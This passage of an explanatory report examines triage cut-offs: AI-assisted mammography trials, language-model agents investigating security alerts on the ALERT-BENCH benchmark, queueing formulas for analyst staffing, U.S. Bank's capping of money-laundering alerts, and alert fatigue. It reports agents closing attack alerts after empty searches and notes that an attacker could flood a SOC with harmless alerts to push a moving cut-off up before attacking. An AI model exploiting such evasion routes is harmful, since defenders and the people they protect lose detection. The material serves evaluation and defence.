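In MASAI, at least one radiologist still looked at every examination, whereas the Spanish AITIC trial tested automatic closure. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) gives the results for 31,301 women screened between March 2022 and January 2024. According to Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, Esperanza Elías-Cabot of the Reina Sofía University Hospital led the team, which used the same software version as MASAI.

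The researchers assessed every woman's images in two parallel processes. In one, two radiologists read the images without seeing each other's verdicts. In the other, the software classified low-risk examinations as normal without a human reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with the software's support.

| | MASAI, standard | MASAI, AI-supported | AITIC, standard | AITIC, AI-supported |
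|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers of low-risk images | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women called back | 2.0% | 2.2% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Reduction in reading | – | 44% | – | 64% |

The MASAI callback figures cover the first 80,033 women. In AITIC, the AI process reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6% and found 15.2% more cancers. It also called back 14.8% more women, which failed the trial's non-inferiority test. Allegretto reports that callbacks passed that test, which contradicts the paper's abstract.

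Applied to all 31,301 women, those rates mean about 30 more cancers detected and 220 more women called back. That is roughly seven extra callbacks per extra cancer, close to the ratio under standard reading. These increases occurred with ordinary two-dimensional mammography. With tomosynthesis, which produces a three-dimensional image, detection and callbacks stayed about the same, although the workload fell by a similar amount.

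Running both processes on the same women makes the comparison precise, because differences between two groups, such as one happening to have more cancers, cannot affect it. AITIC's 95% confidence interval for the increase in detection ran from 7% to 24%, while MASAI's ran from 9% to 51% even though it included more than three times as many women.

The paired design can also reveal cancers that automatic closure would have missed, namely those that two radiologists find in examinations the software classified as low risk. Detection rates alone do not reveal these cases because they show only the net change. A gain of 30 cancers could mean that the AI process found 30 more and lost none, or that it found 50 more and lost 20. Programmes deciding whether to stop reading low-risk images need both numbers because the gains and losses affect different women.

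The design cannot show how many interval cancers would follow if a programme used automatic closure alone. In the trial, when the standard readers found a cancer in a case that the software would have closed, the woman could be treated, and the cancer never became an interval cancer. A cancer that both processes missed would become one, but it would count equally against both. Comparing interval cancers directly requires a design like MASAI's, in which each woman goes through only one process.

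AITIC therefore shows that closing low-risk images unread can save more work than single reading without reducing the total number of cancers found. It provides less assurance about missed harms than MASAI.

### Agents that investigate security alerts

Software can score a mammogram from the images alone, but a security alert often looks the same whether the activity behind it is harmful or harmless. Someone has to search the logs to find out what else happened. A language-model agent can do this by reading the alert, requesting a search, and using the result to decide whether to search again, close the alert or escalate it. The agent in effect applies a single cut-off, between automatic closure and human review, based on its reasoning rather than on a number.

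Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, built ALERT-BENCH, a benchmark that measures how well agents do this. They replayed recordings of a four-day attack on a company network, mixed with routine activity, through the kind of log-search system that SOCs use. They sampled 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of which came from the attack. An agent receives one alert and can search the surrounding records, but cannot see the correct answer.

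They tested five common designs, all using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. One makes a few searches and decides in a single pass. ReAct chooses each search based on the last result. Self-Consistency runs three such investigations and takes a majority vote. Self-Refine criticises and revises its own answer, and Chain-of-Verification writes questions to check its answer before revising it.

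All five designs closed a large share of the attack alerts. The single-pass design did best, missing 40.4%. Chain-of-Verification did worst, missing 70.2%, even though it processed more than six times as much text per alert as the single-pass design.

A common mistake was treating an empty search as proof that an alert was harmless. ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned any records, and 30.3% when at least one did. Four of the five designs closed at least 88% of attack alerts after finding no records.

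An empty search suggests that an alert is harmless only if an attack would probably have left something for that search to find. If a search comes back empty for 60% of attacks and 60% of harmless alerts, an empty result doesn't change the odds of an attack. Something close to this happened on ALERT-BENCH, where agents across the five designs closed an alert 1,148 times after finding no records. In 211 of those cases (18.4%), the alert was an attack. Attacks made up 18.0% of the sample, so closing alerts on this basis worked about as well as closing them at random.

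The habit is easy to overlook because most alerts are harmless. The other 937 closures were correct, and an evaluation based on overall accuracy would have credited the agents for them.

Asking a model to check its own work usually made the result worse. Self-Refine's review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong. Chain-of-Verification's review corrected 25 and made 132 wrong, reducing the number of attack alerts it escalated from 121 to 67. Self-Refine had retrieved no new records in 74 of its 95 changes. This is an extreme case of the shared-evidence problem, because the reviewer had the same records and had already read its own argument.

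The five designs differed in which attacks they missed. The best one escalated 134 of the 225 attack alerts, while 199 were escalated by at least one design. A SOC could therefore run all five and escalate every alert that any of them escalated, but it would also escalate 143 harmless alerts.

#### A design with a separate challenger

Tsegai and colleagues then built a design called AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis). A Strategist decides what to search for, and ordinary software runs the searches and records whether each one found records, found nothing or failed to run. After at most five searches, the Strategist must commit to a verdict and cite its evidence. An Adversary then challenges the verdict. It sees the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning, so it cannot simply follow it. A Judge weighs both sides and either decides or asks for another round of searching,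 with a limit of three rounds.

In one example, the Strategist was 95% confident that seven successful email logins within three minutes indicated an attack. The Adversary pointed out that there were no failed logins and no logins from outside the network, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

AIDA missed 3.1% of attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. Of the alerts it closed, 99.3% were harmless. These results are a large improvement on the five earlier designs, but the separate challenger does not seem to explain the drop in missed attacks. The Judge overturned 31 of the Strategist's 1,247 verdicts, and each change removed a false alarm rather than catching an attack that the Strategist would have closed.

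A smaller test on 300 alerts, 54 of them attacks, supports the same conclusion. The Strategist alone and the full design each caught 50 of the attacks. The full design, which adds the Adversary and Judge, reduced false alarms from five to one but processed more than five times as much text. With the Judge but no Adversary, the design caught 52 attacks and raised four false alarms. Differences of two or four alerts could easily be due to chance, but nothing in this test suggests that the challenge helps catch missed attacks.

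The Strategist's instructions are a more likely explanation. They state that a wrong closure is much worse than a wrong escalation, that an empty search does not show that an alert is harmless, and that in a scan the alert's own contents may be the only sign of an attack. Every design used the same model, alerts and search tools, but the instructions differed. The researchers also adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recording. It is uncertain how much of the improvement came from the wording and how much would carry over to another network.

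#### Why the benchmark flatters simple methods

Two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts on ALERT-BENCH and none of the harmless ones. One fires when a web server returns an error to a faulty request, and the other when the same source causes several such errors. A SOC could therefore write a fixed rule to escalate those two kinds of alert and close all others.

| Method | Attack alerts missed | Harmless alerts escalated | Share of alerts escalated |
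|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 5 (2.2%) | 0 | 17.6% |
| AIDA | 7 (3.1%) | 12 | 18.4% |
| Any of the five designs escalates | 26 (11.6%) | 143 | 27.4% |
| Single-pass agent | 91 (40.4%) | 1 | 10.8% |
| Chain-of-Verification | 158 (70.2%) | 69 | 10.9% |

The fixed rule beats every agent in the table. It would work poorly on a real network, where broken links and mistyped addresses cause web errors all day, but in this sample no harmless alert came from either rule. The benchmark shows that the five common designs reason badly about empty searches, but it contains too few pairs of attacks and similar-looking harmless events to show that AIDA can tell them apart.

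All but five of the attack alerts came from a scanner guessing the names of web directories or looking for weaknesses in WordPress, a program for running websites. Many SOCs would treat these as failed attempts rather than harm. AIDA missed four of the other five, which involved scanning for services or a user gaining higher privileges. Five alerts are too few for a reliable miss rate, but gaining higher privileges is much more serious than guessing directory names.

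AIDA also did well on a recording of a different attack, which included password cracking and data theft. Of the 337 alerts in the recording, 20 came from the attack. AIDA caught 19 of them and raised two false alarms. This is better evidence than a repeat of the first scenario, but both recordings belong to the same family of datasets and 20 attack alerts is a very small sample.

Attacks are also much more common in these samples than in most alert queues. AIDA wrongly escalated 1.2% of harmless alerts. At the supercomputing centre described earlier, that rate would give a team of nine about 160 false escalations a day. Running AIDA there would cost about $1,500 a day, based on the reported figure of about 11 cents an alert.

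### What should justify automatic closure

Usually nobody looks at a closed alert again, so closing an alert should require stronger evidence than escalating it. None of the five common designs worked this way, and four of them retrieved fewer useful results before closing an alert than before escalating one.

AIDA's Judge may close an alert in two cases. In the first, the evidence gives a harmless explanation for the activity, such as a change record showing that an administrator had scheduled it. In the second, the alert itself contains no sign of attack tools, scanning or unusual behaviour, and the search was thorough enough to justify closing it. Finding no related threats is not sufficient alone. Under these rules, AIDA averaged 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one.

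The requirement for an innocent explanation is the stronger of the two, but it can still fail if the evidence for that explanation fits an attack equally well. In the email example, an intruder inside the network with a stolen password could also log in repeatedly without a failed attempt. Months of records showing the user's mail program reconnecting in the same way would be a better reason to close the alert than the absence of failed logins.

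Requiring a thorough search works only if the agent searches for the right thing. In the other attack recording, AIDA's only missed attack came from a scanner trying many web addresses. The Strategist searched for the address in the alert, which the scanner had tried only once, and found only the original alert. The Adversary and Judge saw the same incomplete evidence and agreed to close the alert. Searching for the machine that sent the request would probably have found the rest of the scan. A closure rule could therefore require searches on the user, the source and the affected machine, rather than leaving the choice entirely to the agent.

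Systems also need a rule for cases that remain unclear. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several agents each follow a different investigation procedure, and any one of them can escalate an alert. If none does and the evidence is insufficient, the system labels the alert "undetermined" and counts it as needing no action. Alerts with too little evidence therefore get the same treatment as alerts found to be harmless. Sending undetermined alerts to an analyst would avoid this but lengthen the queue.

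The CORTEX results do not show how many attacks this misses. Wei and colleagues, several of whom work for the security vendor Fluency Security, report that the false-positive rate fell from 24.9% with a single agent to 14.2% with CORTEX. They list recall among their measures but give no figure for it. They also define the false-positive rate by counting alerts that the system wrongly labelled as needing no action. Read literally, that definition describes missed threats rather than false alarms, so the 14.2% is not a reliable measure of either.

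A model may apply even a strictly worded rule badly. Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA's full procedure with five openly available models on the same 300 alerts. Gemma4 31B missed no attacks but raised about 31 false alarms, while Qwen3.5 9B missed 7% of attacks and raised one false alarm. GPT-OSS 120B, a much larger model, missed 39%, and Llama 3.1 8B missed 91%. A SOC that changes the model behind its agent in effect moves the cut-off for automatic closure, even if the instructions stay the same. It would need to test the new model and sample the alerts that model closes before relying on it.

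## Matching alert volume to staff

Wherever an organisation sets its cut-offs, its staff can review only a limited number of alerts. Utilisation is the amount of work arriving divided by the amount the staff can do in the same time. If 40 alerts arrive each hour and each takes 12 minutes to review, they create 480 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep eight analysts fully busy. With ten analysts on duty, utilisation would be 80%.

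### Why alerts wait before staff are fully busy

Eight analysts could keep up only if alerts arrived at an even pace and each took exactly 12 minutes. In practice alerts arrive in clumps, and some take much longer than others. Analysts with nothing to do during a lull can't save that time for the next clump. The closer utilisation gets to 100%, the less spare time analysts have to clear one backlog before another forms.

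The standard formula for the wait is Erlang C, named after the Danish telephone engineer A. K. Erlang. Let a be the work arriving, measured in analysts (here 8), c the number of analysts on duty, and S the mean handling time. The chance that a new alert finds every analyst busy is

P = B / (A + B),

where A = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)! and B = (a^c / c!) × c / (c − a). The mean wait is then

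P × S / (c − a).

With ten analysts, P is 0.41 and the mean wait is 0.41 × 12 / 2, or about 2.5 minutes.

| Analysts on duty | Utilisation | Alerts that have to wait | Mean wait | Alerts waiting over 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 67% | 14% | 0.4 minutes | under 0.1% |
| 10 | 80% | 41% | 2.5 minutes | 3% |
| 9 | 89% | 65% | 7.8 minutes | 19% |
| 8 | 100% | all, eventually | no stable value | all, eventually |

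Cutting the team from ten analysts to nine triples the mean wait. With eight, the queue keeps growing. A team of nine is also sensitive to increases in alert volume. A 5% rise doubles its mean wait to about 16 minutes, and a 10% rise increases it to 55 minutes. With ten analysts, the mean wait after a 10% rise would be about 6 minutes.

At the same utilisation, alerts wait longer when the team is small, because one slow case ties up a larger share of the staff. At 80% utilisation, the mean wait is 21 minutes with two analysts on duty and 2.5 minutes with ten. Even a ten-person SOC, at the top of the most common size range in Crowley's survey, can keep only about two people on duty around the clock if each works 35 hours a week.

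The formula assumes that alerts arrive at random and independently, and that handling times vary widely. With a mean of 12 minutes, about 8% of alerts would take more than half an hour. It also assumes that any analyst can take any alert. If the team of ten split into two specialist groups of five, each with half the alerts, the mean wait would rise from 2.5 to 6.6 minutes. *QUEST* (2021), which describes a simulator of Facebook's content-review queues, lists complex routing and scale as the two main differences between that work and call-centre work.

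Security alerts often break the assumption of independent arrivals, since one scan or one faulty rule can set off hundreds. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, analyse a single queue of work for a human team and give a formula that separates the causes of delay:

mean wait = u / (1 − u) × (1 + v) / 2 × S,

where u is utilisation and v is the variance of handling times divided by the square of their mean. For bursty arrivals, a common approximation replaces the 1 in the middle term with the same measure for the gaps between arrivals. Random arrivals have a value of 1. If bursts raise it to 4 and v is 1, the mean wait is two and a half times as long. A similar adjustment would take the team of ten from 2.5 minutes to roughly 6.

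A large burst of alerts can create a backlog that lasts all day. Suppose 100 extra alerts arrive at once. If ten analysts clear 50 alerts an hour while 40 new ones arrive, the backlog shrinks by ten an hour and takes about ten hours to clear. Nine analysts would need 20 hours. The burst may take less work than this, because an analyst who recognises a common cause can close many of the alerts together.

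Finally, Erlang C assumes that every alert stays in the queue until someone reads it, which isn't true of instant payments. In *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, a suspicious payment settles if no analyst reaches it within the hold window. Cases that leave this way keep the queue short, so a bank that tracks only waiting times could miss that suspicious payments are settling without review.

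### When staffing sets the cut-off

An overloaded team can always raise the cut-off until the queue fits. Waiting times improve at once, and nobody sees the cost.

The earlier detector produced 585 alerts from 10,000 events and caught 90 of the 100 harmful events. If the scores of harmful and harmless events follow two bell curves of equal width, raising the cut-off has the following effects.

| Alerts the team can read | Harmful events in the queue | Missed harms below the cut-off | Precision | Chance of harm for an event at the cut-off |
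|---|---|---|---|---|
| 585 | 90 | 10 | 15% | 2% |
| 300 | 82 | 18 | 27% | 5% |
| 150 | 70 | 30 | 47% | 14% |

With each step, a larger share of alerts are real threats, reaching nearly half in the last row, but the detector then misses three times as many harms as before. The final column shows how far the cut-off has risen above the earlier one of about 2%, which counted a missed harm as 50 false alarms. A team that can read only 150 alerts ignores events with a 14% chance of harm.

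A cut-off can also rise without anyone changing a setting. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer checks AI-generated drafts while other work waits. As the queue grows, time spent on one draft delays more of the other work, so the reviewer's best response is to check only the riskier drafts and spend less time on each. Scrutiny falls in this way even if the reviewer is perfectly rational and never tires.

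*As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored* (Davison, 2026) reports a survey of 250 security professionals in which 40% said their organisations had disabled detection rules, or considered it, because they couldn't investigate the resulting alerts. The figure doesn't separate organisations that disabled rules from those that only considered it, and the survey comes from Prophet Security, which sells AI for investigating alerts.

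### The U.S. Bank case

The best-documented example is U.S. Bank, the fifth-largest bank in the United States. From at least 2009 until 2014, it limited its money laundering alerts to the number its investigators could handle. American banks must file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, when they have reason to suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves illegal funds. The details come from the *Statement of Facts* by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, which the bank's parent company accepted as accurate in a 2018 deferred prosecution agreement.

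The bank's monitoring software scored transactions each month by how unusual they were for the customer. On the vendor's advice, the bank set it to produce a fixed number of alerts instead of every alert above a given level of risk. The bank then cut that number from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even though it was growing. The usual reason given was to free investigators for alerts from 22 separate detection rules, which were more likely to reveal suspicious activity. But the bank also capped alerts from the six rules that produced the most. In June 2013, its report on wire transfers flagged more than 57,000 customers, possibly including duplicates, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

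FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) describes a further limit that stopped an account from triggering another alert under these rules within 90 days of its last one, however suspicious its activity. A review of just three rules in 2013 found that the limit had suppressed about 6,888 productive alerts.

For much of this period the bank had 25 to 30 investigators. In December 2009, its anti-money-laundering officer warned the chief compliance officer that staff were "stretched dangerously thin". He projected 47% more suspicious activity reports than in 2007, with only 15.6% more staff. FinCEN's document describes the 47% as a rise in alerts. After a second memo in April 2010, the bank hired two more investigators.

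The bank knew what it was missing because, from at least 2007, its investigators read samples of activity from just below the alert limits. According to the 2009 memo, 17 of 47 such cases led to a report. The memo gives this rate as 26%, but it is actually 36%. In November 2011, the employee who ran the tests reported that the rates for the four rules tested had averaged between 30% and 80% over the past year. FinCEN gives an overall average of 50%, which means that reading two more alerts would have produced about one more report.

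Staff wanted to lower the thresholds but had nobody to investigate the extra alerts. In April 2012 the bank stopped the tests instead. The reason recorded in the minutes was that most of the customers concerned would eventually cross the threshold anyway. The employee who came up with this reason had based it on a small sample, in which fewer than half of the customers crossed it.

After a new anti-money-laundering officer ordered an end to the monthly quota, the bank replaced it in February 2013 with score thresholds chosen to reproduce the old limit of 500 alerts. Monthly alerts then ranged from 380 to 610. The settings would have looked like ordinary score thresholds to an outsider, so an auditor also needs to know how an organisation chose them. The bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, had repeatedly warned against matching monitoring to staffing levels,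 and bank officials concealed the practice from it.

The bank later re-examined transactions from the six months before it fixed these practices. The review produced 24,179 additional alerts and 2,121 late reports covering about $719 million. FinCEN attributes 1,528 of the reports, covering more than $318 million, to suppressed alerts. The rest involved other failings, such as not monitoring money transfers by non-customers.

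About one in 11 of the additional alerts led to a report, a much lower yield than in the earlier tests, probably because those tests sampled only the cases nearest the cut-off, while the later review covered far more activity. The yield just below a cut-off is therefore a good guide to whether to lower it slightly, but not to how much reportable activity lies further below. Reports also record suspicions rather than proven crimes, so these figures don't measure actual money laundering.

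The law firm Paul Weiss put the 2018 penalties at $613 million in *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018). The agencies' separate figures add up to more because they overlap. FinCEN set its penalty at $185 million, for example, but accepted a $70 million payment to the Treasury and counted payments to other agencies towards the rest. In 2020, FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000. Two subordinates had told him that the caps made the system inadequate. By 2018, the bank employed 228 people whose duties included investigating alerts.

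### Bringing the work within capacity

If the alerts in the earlier example rose from 40 to 50 an hour, ten analysts would be at 100% utilisation and the queue would have no stable length. The team could hire, shorten each review, close more alerts automatically, or vary the cut-off with the load.

Of these options, only hiring leaves both the cut-off and the quality of each review unchanged. Two more analysts on duty would bring the mean wait back to 2.7 minutes, though covering those two seats around the clock would take about ten new employees. Some organisations could not realistically hire enough analysts. In Prophet's survey, investigations took about 75 minutes on average, and more than a quarter of organisations received over 500 alerts a day. Investigating 500 alerts a day at that pace would take 26 analysts on duty at all hours.

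#### Shorter reviews

Cutting each review by 20%, from 12 minutes to 9.6, would also be enough, giving a mean wait of 2.0 minutes. In Prophet's survey, 72% of the organisations already using AI said it had cut investigation time by at least 25%. But Bartolucci and Vivo show that AI can reduce the average time per case and still make the queue longer, because delay also depends on how much handling times vary.

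Suppose one analyst handles four alerts an hour at an average of 12 minutes each, with the same wide variation as before. The mean wait is 48 minutes. An AI tool then prepares each case so that the analyst can check it in 5 minutes, but in 5% of cases the analyst overlooks an error that later takes two hours to fix. The average time per case falls to 5 + (0.05 × 120) = 11 minutes, but the mean wait rises to about 100 minutes because all other alerts have to wait while the analyst fixes an error. A manager who measured only the checking time would miss the longer wait and conclude that the tool had more than halved the work.

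The paper's model also shows when AI can help an overloaded team keep up. If 60 alerts arrived each hour, ten analysts could spend at most 10 minutes on each, on average. If a case handled with AI took 8 minutes, including later repairs, the team would have to handle more than half of its alerts that way. If it took 11 minutes, the queue would keep growing even if AI prepared every case. These results are theoretical and assume a single shared pool of human time. The model also treats missed errors as work that returns. A missed attack that was never discovered would add nothing to the queue, so careless review would look efficient if judged by waiting times alone.

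#### More automatic closure

Closing a fifth of the 50 alerts automatically would return the analysts to 80% utilisation. It would also leave 240 alerts a day unread. If 5% of those involved harm, the system would miss 12 harms a day. At 0.1%, it would miss about one every four days.

Showing that the AI's error rate is low enough to skip review takes many checks. In *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, Cho and Sun (2026) have experts check a sample of the AI's answers, and release answers without review only under rules that pass a statistical test. For a single rule, 59 error-free checks show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free checks, or 600 hours of analysts' time at 12 minutes each. Testing several candidate rules at once requires more checks.

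Cho and Sun tried their method on questions about financial reports. As expert checks accumulated, the share of answers released without review rose from 2.5% to 24.2%, and about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. Simple rules that trusted consistently high scores from an AI checker either exceeded the 5% error limit or released at most 1.3% of answers. Attackers and fraudsters adapt to the systems that screen them, so evidence for closing alerts without review would go out of date sooner than evidence for releasing financial answers.

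*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) proposes a rule for this problem in fraud work. The bank audits randomly chosen cases, uses the results to decide which score ranges it may currently automate, and leaves the rest to analysts. Unlike under U.S. Bank's quota, a shortage of analysts can't by itself justify closing more cases. However, some analysts must spend time on audits even when the queue is long.

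#### A cut-off that moves with the load

A fixed alert cut-off leaves analysts with spare time in quiet hours and too many alerts in busy ones. The cut-off can instead be raised as the queue grows and lowered as it shrinks. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris, 2024) develops an algorithm for social platforms that weighs the harm from leaving a post unreviewed against the delay another review would cause. The algorithm also accounts for the value of what the machine learns from each human decision. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) likewise treats the burden of handing a case to a person as dependent on the state of the queue.

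Raising the cut-off suits temporary surges, provided that analysts return to the postponed alerts when the load falls. If the load never falls, the cut-off stays high and the team ends up with a quota like U.S. Bank's, though a better calculated one. Teams can detect this by tracking the share of postponed alerts still unread after a week.

An attacker can also exploit a moving cut-off by triggering hundreds of harmless alerts to push it up, then carrying out the real attack below it. A SOC could reduce this risk by grouping alerts from the same source before measuring the load, and by keeping the cut-off fixed for alerts about its most sensitive systems.

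### Assigning each case to a person or the machine

One analyst may be good at spotting stolen identities and another at spotting stolen cards, and the machine may outperform both on routine cases. A single cut-off doesn't account for these differences. Learning-to-defer methods estimate who is most likely to be right about a case and assign it accordingly. Early versions ignored workload, so they sent every case to one analyst if that analyst was the best at everything.

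*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) added limits on each person's work. Most of the team worked at Feedzai, which makes fraud-detection software. In their method, DeCCaF, a classifier estimates the chance that a case is fraudulent, and a second model uses past decisions to estimate how likely each analyst is to judge it correctly. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases at once, minimizing the expected cost of errors without exceeding anyone's quota.

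When good analysts are scarce, it matters to consider the whole batch of cases before assigning any of them. Suppose Ana and Ben can each take one case. Ana judges easy cases correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 90% of the time, while Ben's rates are 90% and 60%. If the easy case arrives first and goes to Ana because she is better at it, Ben gets the hard one, and the expected number of correct decisions is 1.55. Giving Ben the easy case and Ana the hard one raises this to 1.80.

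Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on a public dataset of a million artificial bank-account applications, modelled on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, and DeCCaF divided them about equally among a classifier and nine simulated analysts. Across six scenarios, a missed fraud counted as between 3.5 and 88 times as bad as a false alarm.

DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average and was significantly better than an earlier method of learning to defer in five of the six scenarios. In the sixth, where false alarms had the lowest cost and the alert rate was lowest, it did no better than assigning cases at random. In that scenario, the model of the analysts' skill was worse than random guessing at ranking how likely they were to be right. An organisation would therefore need to check that it can predict its analysts' errors before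 using those predictions to assign alerts.

The analysts' errors came from a formula, so the experiment shows that the method can exploit differences in skill if they exist and follow a learnable pattern, but not how large those differences are among real fraud analysts. The researchers also created the analysts so that, on average, their decisions would cost less than rejecting every flagged application, which guaranteed that people would add some value. FiFAR, a dataset for testing such methods, has the same limitation. *PixSim* describes it as a synthetic fraud setting with simulated experts.

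*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) later relaxed some of these assumptions. It models a person's accuracy as changing with accumulated work, rising at first as they learn and then falling as they tire, so each assignment affects how well that person will handle the next one.

*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) presents a method that learns each agent's strengths as cases arrive. Some of the tests use judgements by real people. Wu, Kher and Smyth prove that the best policy sets a penalty for using each agent's time and gives each case to the agent with the highest expected accuracy after subtracting that penalty. Suppose an analyst would be right 90% of the time and the machine 85%. The analyst takes the case if the analyst's penalty is 3 points higher than the machine's, but the machine takes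 it if the difference is 10 points. In practice, the method raises an agent's penalty whenever that agent has recently had more than their share of the work.

When analysts can't review every alert, they should get the cases where they improve most on the machine, which may not be the riskiest or the hardest. Review adds only 5 percentage points of accuracy on cases where the machine is right 55% of the time and the analyst 60%, but 25 points where the machine is right 70% of the time and the analyst 95%. Sending analysts the cases the machine is least sure about would give them the first kind and waste much of their time. When missed harms are worse than false alarms, the comparison should weight errors by their severity instead of using accuracy alone.

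Wu and colleagues found that assigning cases to people, classifiers and language models based on content worked better than assigning them at random. But the people in those tests were annotators labelling data, and neither this study nor DeCCaF assigned live alerts to working fraud analysts. It is uncertain whether the gains would hold in a real team, where analysts change jobs, fraud patterns shift and the true outcome of a case may take months to emerge.

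Alves and colleagues also point out that a case-assignment system like theirs could make the best analyst's error rate look worse than a colleague's by sending that analyst the hardest cases. They suggest giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases as well, so that managers can compare staff fairly. Those cases would also provide fresh data for the model of each analyst's skill.

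## How workload and rare harms affect attention

In experiments, people's speed and judgement both vary with the mix of cases they see. Staffing formulas usually hold both constant, for example at 12 minutes per alert and 90% of real alerts recognised.

### Ability and willingness

Signal detection theory separates two ways in which an analyst's judgement can change. Each case leaves an impression of how suspicious it looks. Harmful cases look more suspicious on average, but the two kinds overlap, so the analyst needs a personal threshold for calling a case harmful. If H is the share of harmful cases that the analyst calls harmful, and F is the share of harmless cases that the analyst calls harmful, then

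d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F)),

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1). The first number, d′, measures the ability to tell harmful from harmless cases. The second, c, is the criterion, which measures reluctance to call a case harmful. It is zero for someone who leans neither way and positive for someone who leans towards "harmless". Psychologists call d′ "sensitivity", but it is not the same thing as recall, which also goes by that name.

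In the running example, an analyst reads 585 alerts, of which 90 are real. The table shows what happens if that analyst becomes more reluctant to judge an alert real, or loses half the ability to tell real alerts from false ones.

| Analyst | d′ | c | Real alerts missed | False alarms confirmed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 2.6 | 0.03 | 9 | 45 | 91% |
| More reluctant | 2.6 | 0.78 | 27 | 9 | 94% |
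| Less able | 1.3 | 0.03 | 24 | 123 | 75% |

The reluctant analyst misses three times as many attacks as before, but a manager who tracked only accuracy would see an improvement, because most alerts are false. The last two analysts miss about the same number of attacks, so telling them apart requires both error rates. They need different help, since rest or training might restore lost ability, while a reluctant analyst needs a reason to lower the threshold.

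### Frequent false alarms

People can trust an alarm by acting when it sounds (compliance) or by relaxing when it doesn't (reliance). False alarms mainly reduce compliance, and missed harms mainly reduce reliance.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) reviews laboratory studies in which people learned that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, and then acted on it about that often. This is a poor strategy if they can't tell real alarms from false ones. When 25% of alarms are real, someone who acts on a random quarter of them catches only a quarter of the harms and makes the right choice 62.5% of the time. Acting on every alarm would catch all the harms, and ignoring every alarm would be right 75% of the time. When people have no means of checking alarms, they tend towards acting on all of them or ignoring all of them.

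Security analysts can check alarms, and the experiment tested what happens when people can do so. The researchers recruited 52 volunteers at a US university, mostly through computing courses and email lists. Each volunteer judged 50 alarms about a user logging in from two cities in less time than it takes to travel between them. The researchers randomly split the volunteers into two groups, and 25 of the alarms were real for one group and seven for the other. They gave the volunteers a guide to assessing the alarms but didn't tell them what share was false or whether their answers were right.

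| | Half of alarms false | 86% of alarms false |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms escalated (median) | 83% | 86% |
| Real alarms escalated (mean) | 78% | 69% |
| Precision of escalations (median) | 80% | 33% |
| Time per alarm (mean) | 15.6 seconds | 21.4 seconds |

The difference in real alarms escalated was not statistically significant. The fall in precision was significant, but it doesn't mean the second group's judgement was worse. Someone who escalates 78% of real alarms and 25% of false ones would have a precision of 76% in the first queue and 34% in the second, because the second contains more false alarms. The published averages imply that both groups escalated roughly a quarter of the false alarms. The clearest change in behaviour was that people facing more false alarms took longer over each one.

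This is evidence against the idea that false alarms immediately make people careless, but the session lasted under an hour, so it doesn't show much about the effect of months of false alarms. With only seven real alarms per person in the second group, the experiment could also easily have missed a moderate drop in detection. Hospitals provide some evidence over longer periods. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, cite research linking nurses' exposure to needless alarms with slower responses.

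#### When ignoring alerts makes sense

Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed an analyst whose customer sold a product called a "drop table". Those words are also a database command that attackers use, so every sale set off an alarm. The SOC couldn't switch off the detection rule because it also covered real attacks, so the sensible response was to skip the alarms that matched a sale.

Ignoring a class of alerts because they have always been harmless is harder to justify. Suppose an alert takes 12 minutes to read, the analyst recognises 90% of real ones, and a missed attack costs as much as 1,000 hours of work. Reading the alerts is then worthwhile if more than about one in 4,500 is harmful. An analyst who has correctly closed 300 in a row as harmless can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 1%. The analyst would have to close about 13,500 in a row to show with the same confidence that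 the class isn't worth reading. A known harmless cause therefore justifies ignoring alerts much sooner than a run of false alarms does, but only the alerts that the cause explains.

An analyst who stops reading a class of alerts won't notice if it changes. Ndichu and colleagues warn that blanket suppression and skimming by severity leave blind spots that skilled attackers can exploit. In the Target breach, the company's SOC in Bangalore picked up the malware alarm and escalated it, but the SOC in Minneapolis ignored it. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that staff may have been sceptical of the recently installed tool.

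Security researchers often call this problem alert fatigue. Ndichu and colleagues define it as any of three measures exceeding what a SOC can tolerate:

- the share of harmless alerts that analysts label malicious
- the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision
- the drop in analysts' accuracy since the start of the shift

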